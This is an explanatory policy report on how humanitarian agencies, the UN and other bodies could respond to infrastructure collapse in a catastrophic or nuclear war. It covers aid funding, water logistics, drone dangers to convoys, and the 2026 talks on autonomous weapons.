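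Sweden advises households to prepare to manage on their own for a week. In November 2024 it began sending every household a booklet that explains how to store water and food, keep warm without electricity, find a shelter and recognise false information. If most households can manage for a week, emergency crews can spend that week on hospitals, care homes and people who could not prepare. Poorer families have less money to stock up on food and less room to store it.

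Ukraine had to improvise much of its emergency support for civilians during the war. Since late 2022 it has opened thousands of "Points of Invincibility", heated tents and rooms in public buildings where people can warm up, charge a phone and get online. They are much cheaper than backup power for every flat, and they let people contact the emergency services. Each one needs a generator, fuel and an internet connection that doesn't depend on the local grid, and people who can't get down the stairs need someone to come to them.

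## How much could humanitarian organisations do in a catastrophic war?

In a long regional war, humanitarian organisations could save many lives, mostly by helping local repair crews and clinics keep working. They could not supply a whole country that had lost its power and water, and they could do very little in the first days after a nuclear attack on a city. They are also short of money. By early December 2026, donors had given less than half of what the UN and its partners requested for the year.

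### How does a large aid operation start?

The affected government normally has to request or accept international help. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, can then send a small assessment team within about two days. The team estimates how many people lack water, food, shelter or medical care, at first from satellite images, phone calls and a few quick visits. About a week later, OCHA usually publishes an appeal to donor governments, which sets out what the agencies plan to do over the next few months and how much it will cost. A UN emergency fund can pay for the first work before donations arrive.

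The agencies divide the work by sector, each with a lead agency. The World Food Programme, for example, coordinates transport for the other agencies as well as providing food. Without this division, too many charities might bring blankets while nobody supplied chlorine to treat water.

Humanitarian organisations draw their first supplies from stockpiles of tents, water tanks, generators and medical kits. One of the largest stockpiles is in Dubai. Iran fired more than 1,800 drones at the United Arab Emirates in the first month of the 2026 war, so a regional war could close the port or airport that the supplies leave from.

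Aid workers also have to negotiate access with everyone who controls part of the road. Suppose a lorry bound for a hospital has to cross areas held by two armies and a militia, and each independently lets it through 80% of the time. It will reach the hospital on about half of its journeys.

### How much money is there?

The UN publishes a worldwide humanitarian plan, the Global Humanitarian Overview, each December. In the latest edition, the UN estimates that 234 million people need emergency help, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The UN wants $37 billion to help 148 million of them in 2027.

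For 2026 the UN had requested $33 billion to help 135 million people, and by early December it had received about $15 billion, or 45%. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that agencies reached 95 million people, while 31 million with severe needs got no help. According to the UN's aid chief, Tom Fletcher, the 2025 appeal had raised only $12 billion, the lowest in a decade (Third World Network, 2025).

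Large donors have cut their budgets. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Millions in need will not get aid* (2025) lists an American suspension of most aid projects in January 2025, a British cut from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and a Dutch cut of €2.4 billion. The UN refugee agency had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026, and it reduced its request to $7.1 billion for 2027, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026). The number of displaced people is still close to a record, so the lower request probably reflects what donors are likely to give.

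The UN's plan for 2027 would cost an average of $250 per person. In the Palestinian territories, where war has destroyed much of the infrastructure, it would cost $4.6 billion for about three million people, or more than $1,500 each. If a catastrophic war left another 30 million people in need, helping them at the average rate would cost $7.5 billion, half of what the whole 2026 appeal raised. At the Palestinian rate, it would cost $46 billion, more than the UN wants for the entire world in 2027.

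These totals leave out some aid. The ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières raise their own money, and governments pay for much of the help their own people receive. A rich country such as Taiwan might not need foreign money, but it would still need ship operators willing to sail there.

### Water for three million people

Most aid agencies follow the Sphere handbook of minimum standards, which recommends at least 15 litres of water per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. A city of three million people therefore needs at least 45,000 cubic metres a day. A lorry that carries 10 cubic metres and makes five trips a day delivers 50 cubic metres, so the city would need at least 900 lorries.

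At five trips each, 900 lorries would make 4,500 trips a day. Over a 12-hour day, a full lorry would have to leave about every ten seconds. If each lorry takes ten minutes to fill, the city would need 63 filling points in constant use. If air-raid alerts and detours cut each lorry to three trips a day, the city would need 1,500 lorries.

Aid agencies have run much smaller operations than this. In 2013, lorries brought about 4,000 cubic metres of water a day to Za'atari in Jordan, then one of the largest refugee camps in the world. That is less than a tenth of the amount in the example, and Jordan was at peace. In the summer of 2016, about two million people in the Syrian city of Aleppo lost running water after fighting damaged the electricity supply to the pumps. Wells and lorries supplied only part of the city.

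Pumping the same water through pipes takes little energy. Lifting 45,000 cubic metres a day by 50 metres requires about 430 kilowatts, or 640 if a third of the water leaks out. Diesel generators would burn about 3,800 litres a day to supply 640 kilowatts, whereas the 900 lorries would burn about 31,500 litres a day if each round trip were 20 kilometres. A single ten-tonne load of chlorine powder could disinfect the piped water for about seven weeks.

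A real city would need more power than this, because it has many pumping stations and its treatment works also use electricity. But the difference is large enough that restoring the mains should almost always come first, since a crew that gets one big pump running again can do more than hundreds of drivers.

Sometimes the mains can't be restored quickly, for example when bombing has broken the pipes in hundreds of places or destroyed the desalination plant that fed them. Agencies would then have to send water by lorry to hospitals and shelters first and give everyone else less. Supplying three million people with three litres each, enough for little more than drinking, would take 180 lorries. People could not wash properly with so little water, so diarrhoea and cholera would spread more easily.

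Food is much lighter. A basic dry ration is about half a kilogram per person per day, so three million people need about 1,500 tonnes a day, or 75 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each.

### How dangerous has aid work become?

Attackers killed 350 aid workers in 2025, according to Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2026* (2026). Only 2024 was worse, with 387 deaths. Gaza accounted for 186 of the 2025 deaths, 68% of them from aerial bombardment. Another 71 died in Sudan, mostly from small arms. Deccan Chronicle's *At Least 326 UN Aid Workers Killed in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 aid workers died in the three years to 2025, compared with 377 in the three years before.

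The number of aid workers killed, injured or kidnapped reached a record 907 in 2025, 74 more than in 2024. Ammon News' *Attacks on aid workers hit record high in 2025, UN says* (2026) attributes the record partly to armed drones. But deaths fell by 37 and injuries rose by 14, while kidnappings, whose increase drones can't explain, rose by 97.

Drones explain more of the danger in some countries. Violent incidents affecting aid workers in Ukraine rose from 22 to 34 in 2025, which Humanitarian Outcomes attributes to expanded drone warfare. The worldwide death toll among aid workers has fallen in 2026, probably in large part because of the ceasefire in Gaza. At least 117 were killed in the first eleven months. None of these counts shows how many of the attacks involved AI.

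### What does AI-enabled war do to aid?

Aid workers face the most danger on the road, where 27% of the incidents in 2025 took place. Drivers used to be fairly safe beyond the range of artillery, but a drone can search a road far behind the front and follow a lorry until it stops. allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026), an OCHA statement, reports that attacks hit four aid convoys in Ukraine in one week in May.

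AI could make this worse even if nobody wants to attack aid. A drone that has lost its radio link may correctly identify a lorry but not whether it carries flour or shells. Its software might also miss a red cross on the roof unless the designers had trained it to detect one.

Repeat strikes keep rescuers away. On 25 August 2025, Israeli forces hit Nasser hospital in southern Gaza and hit it again minutes later, after rescuers and journalists had arrived. At least 20 people died. Rescuers who expect a second strike may wait before they approach, and a person with severe bleeding can die while they wait. Software that assesses damage faster could let an attacker strike again sooner. No public evidence shows that AI played a role in the second strike on the hospital.

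Aid groups try to protect themselves by telling the warring parties where their staff are and where they are going, a practice called humanitarian notification. This failed in Gaza on 1 April 2024, when Israeli drones struck three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, and killed seven people. The charity had agreed the journey with the Israeli military. The military's inquiry found that the drone team mistook the passengers for Hamas gunmen and that officers had not properly passed on or read the details of the journey.

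Even a careful system loses some notices. If notices pass through five offices and each office forwards 98% of what it receives, about one in ten never arrives. Out of 200 convoys, about 19 would travel without the protection they expected.

Software could shorten this chain by adding each notified convoy directly to the map that targeting officers use. But a drone already in the air without a radio link can't receive the update. A party that wants to stop aid could also use the map to find the convoys.

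Aid agencies increasingly give people money instead of goods, because it is cheaper to deliver and lets families buy what they need. An agency typically sends a code to someone's phone, which the person uses to withdraw cash or pay in a shop. This fails if the phone network, the bank or the shop's card terminal stops working. McAvoy and colleagues add that people without phones can't report their situation, so the agency may not know that the payments have stopped. To replace the payments, it has to bring in banknotes or food on roads that are becoming more dangerous.

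Lack of money makes aid work more dangerous. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2025* (2025) found that aid organisations were cutting security jobs and communications, which left them to choose between taking more risks and abandoning communities.

### What could anyone do after a nuclear explosion?

The most detailed study of the UN's ability to respond to nuclear explosions is *An Illusion of Safety* (Borrie and Caughley, 2014), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Borrie and Caughley interviewed UN staff and examined cases ranging from one small explosion to a regional nuclear war in South Asia. They wanted to test a conclusion from a 2013 conference in Oslo that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency. They largely agreed, although they thought some governments might cope with a single explosion in certain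 circumstances.

Borrie and Caughley found that the UN had no coherent plan for responding to a nuclear detonation. Some staff assumed that a plan existed and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would lead it. Some agencies thought their responsibilities covered accidents at nuclear power stations but not weapons, or covered a terrorist bomb but not one used by a state. Nobody was clearly responsible for measuring radiation or decontaminating people in the field. Fear of another explosion could also keep aid teams out.

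International help would take days or longer to arrive, so the first response would fall to whatever local authorities survived. The UN could do more in the following weeks by helping people who had fled, setting up medical care and giving reliable advice about radiation.

The Red Cross reached a similar conclusion more recently. The ICRC's *The humanitarian impacts of nuclear weapons* (2025), a joint statement with the federation of national societies, describes two conferences that examined a single 100-kiloton explosion over a capital city. Tens of thousands of people would die immediately, and hundreds of thousands would have burns, blast injuries or radiation sickness. Many of the officials who normally organise rescues would be dead. Survivors near the centre would get little or no help unless they could reach places dozens of kilometres away.

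The Red Cross concludes that no adequate capacity exists to help the victims of a nuclear attack. It campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it has a reason to stress how bad the result would be, but its conclusion is convincing because even a well-prepared country has few specialised burn beds. If 5,000 people had severe burns and hospitals could free 100 such beds, 98% of the patients would not get one.

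Ordinary hospitals could take some burn patients. *Medical Response Framework for Catastrophic Burn and Radiation Mass Casualties* (Romanowski, Ryan, Jeng et al., 2026) describes how Ukrainian doctors had to extend burn care to hospitals that were not burn centres after the 2022 invasion. But they had foreign help, and most of the country's hospitals were still standing.

Advice to shelter indoors may be the most useful help on the first day. Radiation from fallout drops to about a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, and to about a hundredth after two days. People downwind can therefore avoid much of the dose by staying in a basement or the middle of a large building for the first day or two. They need to hear this within minutes, perhaps on a battery radio, because many will want to flee. Borrie and Caughley warn that a mass exodus could cripple the rescue.

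Some preparation has taken place since their study. *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2024), from the US emergency agency FEMA, now covers larger explosions and includes a chapter on public alerts. More than 75 countries took part in a 36-hour IAEA exercise in June 2025, according to WHO (2025). But it simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear power plant, and Borrie and Caughley had found that plans for accidents would not simply carry over to nuclear weapons.

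The United Nations has also appointed 21 experts to carry out its first broad study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. Their final report is due in 2027, according to Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation.

A nuclear explosion would also harm people who depend on aid elsewhere. Bagshaw (2014), in *Population Displacement*, warns that helping people who fled the explosion while keeping other operations going would be a fundamental challenge for the aid system. If agencies moved a fifth of their staff and money to the new disaster, and the number of people they helped elsewhere fell in proportion, about 19 million of the 95 million people they reached in 2026 would lose aid.

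### What would a workable plan contain?

A plan for any of these wars should start with triggers that release aid before the debate over how bad things are has finished. The UN's emergency fund already does this for some natural disasters. In July 2020, it released money for Bangladesh based on a flood forecast, before the water peaked. No similar rule appears to exist for war, but one might release money and equipment once a city of more than 500,000 people had gone without mains water for 48 hours.

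Borrie and Caughley suggested that the UN consider automatically treating a nuclear explosion in a populated area as a highest-level emergency. The UN would then assume that the affected state wanted help unless the state said otherwise, which would matter most if the government was too badly damaged to ask. There is no public sign that the UN has adopted the idea, and a government at war might see it as an intrusion.

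Local responders have to be able to act when they are cut off. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, networks of neighbourhood volunteers, have run communal kitchens in places that international agencies could not reach, but many of the kitchens closed in early 2025 when US funding stopped. Groups like these need cash, fuel and radios in advance, and permission to spend without approval from the capital. *Life By Life* (allAfrica, 2025) reports that the UN said in December 2025 it was shifting power to local organisations. This part of the plan exists in places but depends heavily on foreign donors.

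Utilities need spare parts because repairing water mains saves many lorry trips. Ukraine's partners have sent it thousands of tonnes of energy equipment, but organised most of this after the attacks began. There is no worldwide wartime reserve of large transformers. Pumps, pipe clamps and chlorine are much cheaper to store than transformers. Each water company could list the ten parts whose loss would stop its supply and agree with neighbouring companies which of them will stock each part.

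Evacuation can be easier than bringing in water if repairs will take a long time. Moving three million people in 50-seat buses takes 60,000 trips, about as many as the water lorries would make in 13 days. The bus trips would be longer, and the evacuees would need homes and water where they arrived. Ukraine's railways carried about four million people in the first months of the 2022 invasion, so evacuation on this scale is possible while trains still run. But during the siege of Mariupol that spring, several agreed evacuations failed because the shooting didn't stop.

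Humanitarian organisations also need rules for rationing help. The UN already rations money. In June 2025, after the first cuts, it reduced its appeal to $29 billion for the 114 million people with the most urgent needs. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) likewise puts 87 million people first, at a cost of $23 billion. These decisions draw on surveys and weeks of discussion.

A city under attack has to ration within hours. Suppose 10,000 litres of diesel a day reach the city of three million. The water pumps need 3,800 litres, and two large hospitals with 400-kilowatt generators need 4,800. That leaves 1,400 litres for phone masts, ambulances and heated shelters, and none for most offices. Sweden already ranks its electricity users so that grid companies know which ones to keep supplied in a shortage. Without an agreed ranking, the fuel may go to whoever has the best contacts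 or the most weapons.

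## Which international bodies could act, and what have governments agreed?

No international body can force a great power to stop bombing a neighbour's power stations, and none has published a worldwide plan for responding to infrastructure collapse in several countries at once. International bodies can do smaller things that save lives, such as sending generators, arranging a truce around a broken power line, or paying teachers' wages. Governments have agreed on little about military AI. In November 2026 they decided to write "an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

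| Body | Prevention | Crisis | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Sanctions and arms embargoes | Ceasefire demands, aid without a government's consent | Peacekeepers |
| UN General Assembly | Treaty talks by majority vote | Recommendations only | Registers of damage |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Safety standards for nuclear plants | Monitors and local repair truces | Technical help |
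| NATO | Deterrence and preparedness targets | Defence of its members | Little |
| European Union | Rules for infrastructure operators | Generators and imported electricity | Loans and grants |
| World Bank | Little | Money for wages and pensions | Damage assessments and loans |

### What can the Security Council do?

The Security Council has the strongest powers, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2014, for example, it let aid convoys enter Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

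In April 2021 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including Russia, voted for Resolution 2573, which condemned attacks on the infrastructure civilians need to survive. The resolution restated existing law and set no penalty for breaking it. Russia began its campaign against Ukraine's grid a year and a half later.

An earlier resolution, from 2018, is more practical because it asks the Secretary-General to alert the Council quickly when a war threatens to cause famine. For power and water, the Council relies mostly on his regular reports, which come too late to help a city whose water pumps have just stopped.

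Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto these measures. Russia vetoed a draft resolution in February 2022 that would have required it to withdraw from Ukraine, and another in November 2024 on protecting civilians in Sudan, which the other fourteen members supported. The United States vetoed six drafts on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. A war between great powers would do the most damage, and it would involve at least one permanent member, which could veto the Council's response.

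Even if no member vetoes a Security Council decision, someone has to enforce it. Since 2004, the Council has had an arms embargo on Darfur, in western Sudan, but not on the rest of the country. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year.

The Council has started to discuss the technology itself, holding an open debate on 24 November 2026 on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC (2026), argued there that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control. Such a debate puts governments' views on record but does not oblige them to act.

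When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter, but it can only make recommendations. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly's votes are more useful for starting efforts that don't need the attacker's cooperation, such as a treaty or a register of damage claims.

### Who helps a nuclear plant that loses grid power?

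The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, has kept monitors at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. The plant's six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still gives off heat, and the pumps that cool it need electricity.

The plant lost all outside power at least ten times between 2022 and the end of 2025. The longest outage lasted about a month, in September and October 2025, while diesel generators ran the pumps. The IAEA persuaded both armies to hold their fire near the damaged lines while crews repaired them. A plant that keeps ten days' diesel on site would need another 20 days' worth delivered by road to get through an outage that long.

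The agency can't order a truce or guard a fuel convoy. Its approach worked because both sides wanted the plant intact. It might fail if one side stopped wanting that, or if several plants in different countries lost power in the same week and each needed its own negotiation.

### NATO and the European Union

NATO's main contribution is deterrence, since an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. In 2016 its members also agreed on seven basic requirements for preparedness, which include keeping the government working, supplying energy, food and water, and coping with mass casualties. Each government carries out its own preparations, and NATO reviews them.

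In 2025 NATO allies set a target of spending 5% of national output on defence by 2035. Up to 1.5% of output can go to related needs such as protecting infrastructure, and some of that may be spending on roads and bridges that countries had planned anyway. NATO also bought a version of Maven, an AI targeting system, in 2025, so it has an interest in using such systems as well as in defending against them.

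The EU is better equipped for civilian emergencies. When a country asks for help through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, other governments offer equipment and the EU pays much of the transport cost. The EU also owns reserves, including generators, many of which it has sent to Ukraine. This arrangement depends on most member countries being safe. If Poland, Romania and Germany lost power at the same time, they would need the generators they now donate for their own use.

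### What did states agree about autonomous weapons?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next.

Governments decided that a group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the final document, the group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, to specify how the law of war applies to these weapons and consider whether the law needs developing. In 2028 it will report to the member states and recommend whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. The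 group must adopt that report by consensus, so one state can block the recommendation.

The group now has to write an instrument, which goes slightly further than its previous task of writing "elements" of one. It finished the elements on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's presentation.

Most of the states wanted more. The proposals differed mainly in what the group would write and how soon.

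| Proposal | Text | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, led by none in particular | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Peru's ambassador | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was due to chair one of the conference's committees. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer circulated his compromise in October.

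### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never formally adopted one. A clear majority still backed Schialer's plan early in the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes what happened to the plan in private. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained an instruction for the experts to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 the draft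 no longer contained them. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The change of verb may matter less than the missing prohibitions, because the same diplomats will do the drafting whether they are "negotiating" or "elaborating." If the mandate had mentioned prohibitions, it would have been harder for a state to argue in 2027 that the group should not write any.

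### What are each side's reasons?

Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Russia also cited its earlier paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The argument about existing law has some merit, since an attacker who sends a drone against a hospital breaks the law however the drone works. But existing law doesn't specify how long a drone may search without supervision, or over how large an area.

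According to 日本時事新聞's summary of a 4 November paper, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text more easily than a binding one as technology changes, and can apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are needed.

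The American five-year plan weakens the argument about speed, because it would have produced a first version by the end of 2029, later than either proposal for a protocol. States can also abandon a non-binding text as quickly as they adopt it. The argument about revision is stronger because amending a treaty takes years, but negotiators could put the general limits in a protocol and the technical details in guidelines.

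Supporters of a treaty reply that states wrote the law of war to govern human decisions. The seven states argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes while drafting, instead of holding another round of discussions first. Frederico Meyer of Brazil said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

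The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies is a moral problem that better technology can't fix. This objection would hold even if drones made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so the American argument about civilian safety doesn't refute it. People who care mainly about the number of deaths may not accept the objection.

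*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made similar demands before the conference. Campaigners add that autonomous weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that even individuals and criminal groups could buy or build some of them. That is a good reason to act quickly, but such groups don't sign treaties, so a protocol would reach them only through controls on what states and companies sell.

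Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could focus on its shortcomings. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended it as the largest step forward possible under the consensus rule.

### How many states want a treaty?

Counts of supporting states range from about 70 to 163 because they measure different kinds of support. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 states that support a binding instrument and lists just over 70 that were ready by August to negotiate from the experts' text.

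Sixty-six of those 70 or so states belong to the CCW and make up 52% of its members. That would have been enough to start negotiations by majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so one objection could have blocked them even if 127 members had agreed.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Løvold thinks they now have to. The treaty could contain clear bans, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out. It might still discourage companies from making the weapons. However, members might later leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

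Even a strong protocol would not cover most of the attacks on Ukraine's grid. The experts' description of an autonomous weapon excludes cases in which the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and time. It therefore excludes a drone that flies to a substation its crew selected, and it also excludes Maven and hacking programs. The rules would matter more for a drone that searches a road for lorries. The September text suggests limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of such a search, and letting people stop the weapon where feasible. Such limits could benefit repair crews and aid convoys most.

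### What have the United States and China agreed?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should always stay under human control.

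US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The claim therefore rests on one official's account, which China could later dispute.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The agreement isn't a treaty, and nobody can inspect compliance, but each government can quote the other's account.

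Bessent's wording is also so broad that an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list would count as involved in the decision. A useful written version would specify what the officer has to check and whether the rule covers cyberattacks.

The incident channel could help sooner. If an AI program from one country started shutting down ports in the other, a quick call could establish whether anyone had ordered it. This depends on the other side answering, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could reduce the risk of an unanswered call by agreeing in advance which incidents require an answer and within how many hours.

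### Who pays to rebuild?

The World Bank can help a state keep working during a war as well as afterwards. Since 2022 it has channelled donors' money to Ukraine's government to pay pensions and the wages of teachers and emergency workers. It also helps produce the damage assessments that donors use.

The World Bank lends only to governments that its members recognise and that have kept up repayments on earlier loans. Iran has had no new World Bank loan since 2005, and the United States opposes lending to it, so Iran may have to pay for most of its estimated $270 billion in war damage itself. In October 2025, the UN, the EU and the World Bank estimated that Gaza would need roughly $70 billion to rebuild, but Gaza has no state that could borrow the money.

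Ukraine has far more support, but still not enough to rebuild, which would cost about $59 billion a year for ten years. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend it €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, with about two thirds intended for military needs. That leaves about €15 billion a year, and the government needs much of it for wages and services.

Many of Ukraine's supporters want Russia to pay for the damage. After a UN General Assembly vote in 2022, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a register of damage claims. More than 30 states signed a treaty in December 2025 to create a commission that will judge the claims. A family can now record the loss of its house, but nobody has settled where the money for compensation will come from. The EU holds about €210 billion in frozen Russian state assets, which would cover roughly two fifths of the rebuilding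 cost if governments agreed to use them all.

### Does anyone have a plan for several countries at once?

The EU has the closest thing to an international response plan. In 2024 its governments adopted a blueprint for incidents that seriously disrupt essential services in six or more member states, and for some smaller incidents. It sets out who shares information, who coordinates the response and how governments agree on what to tell the public. But it is a non-binding recommendation, it covers only Europe, and it can't make up for a lack of stored equipment.

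Other plans cover one commodity or one region. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and members have released stocks together several times. No such arrangement exists for large transformers. The Arab Gulf states have linked their power grids, so one can send electricity to another, but they have no comparable network for drinking water.

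In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for complex global shocks, meaning events that disrupt many countries and sectors at once. His examples included a pandemic, a major cyber disruption and a break in global trade. The platform would have been a set of agreed procedures rather than a new organisation. The Secretary-General would have activated them to bring governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies together for a limited time. Some governments worried that the platform would give him too much power or duplicate the work of existing bodies.

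In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments kept the idea of complex global shocks and the Secretary-General's role in bringing people together, but dropped the proposed platform. They asked him to consider ways to improve the UN's response within his existing powers. They also specified that armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although it can have effects across many sectors. A bombed national grid would probably not qualify, but the loss of shipping, food exports and card payments across three regions might. Under that reading, the UN would begin its special response only after the damage had spread.

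In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel on the effects of nuclear war, despite opposition from France, Russia and Britain. The panel is studying local and worldwide effects, from the first days to decades later. Its 2027 report could help planners estimate how many people would need food after a nuclear war, but another body would still have to decide which ports to use and who sends the ships.

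### A new institution, or money for the old ones?

Aid agencies plan for people who need help, engineers plan for their own grids, and the Security Council deals with the war. Supporters of a new institution can point out that no existing body plans across all three. An organisation with its own staff and stockpile could do so, and its founders could let it act without the Council's permission.

A new organisation would depend on the same governments for money and access. It would compete with the UN for funds, and the UN is already $18 billion short of what it requested for 2026. A government that refuses entry to OCHA's convoys would be unlikely to admit the new organisation's. The organisation would also take years to set up.

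The cost depends heavily on what the new body would do. An office of 50 planners at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, less than a thousandth of the UN's shortfall. Forty large transformers at $5 million each would cost $200 million, not including storage.

Sharing a stockpile saves money only if the members don't all need it at the same time. Suppose each of ten countries might need 20 spare transformers after a heavy attack. If each bought its own, they would need 200 in total. If planners expect attacks on no more than three of the countries at once, a shared stockpile of 60 is enough. But if a war hits six of them, they need 120, and the stockpile covers only half. Members who foresee this will be tempted to keep their own spares, so the members need to agree before a war on who gets the shared ones first.

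The better choice for now is a small planning office inside an existing body, probably OCHA, with most of the new money going to repair parts and to the agencies that already work in war zones. The office would need the authority to consult utilities, data centre operators and armed forces, which OCHA does not usually plan with. It would not need a treaty, because the Pact already asks the Secretary-General to look for improvements within existing powers. Guterres's successor, who takes over in January 2027, could assign the first staff.
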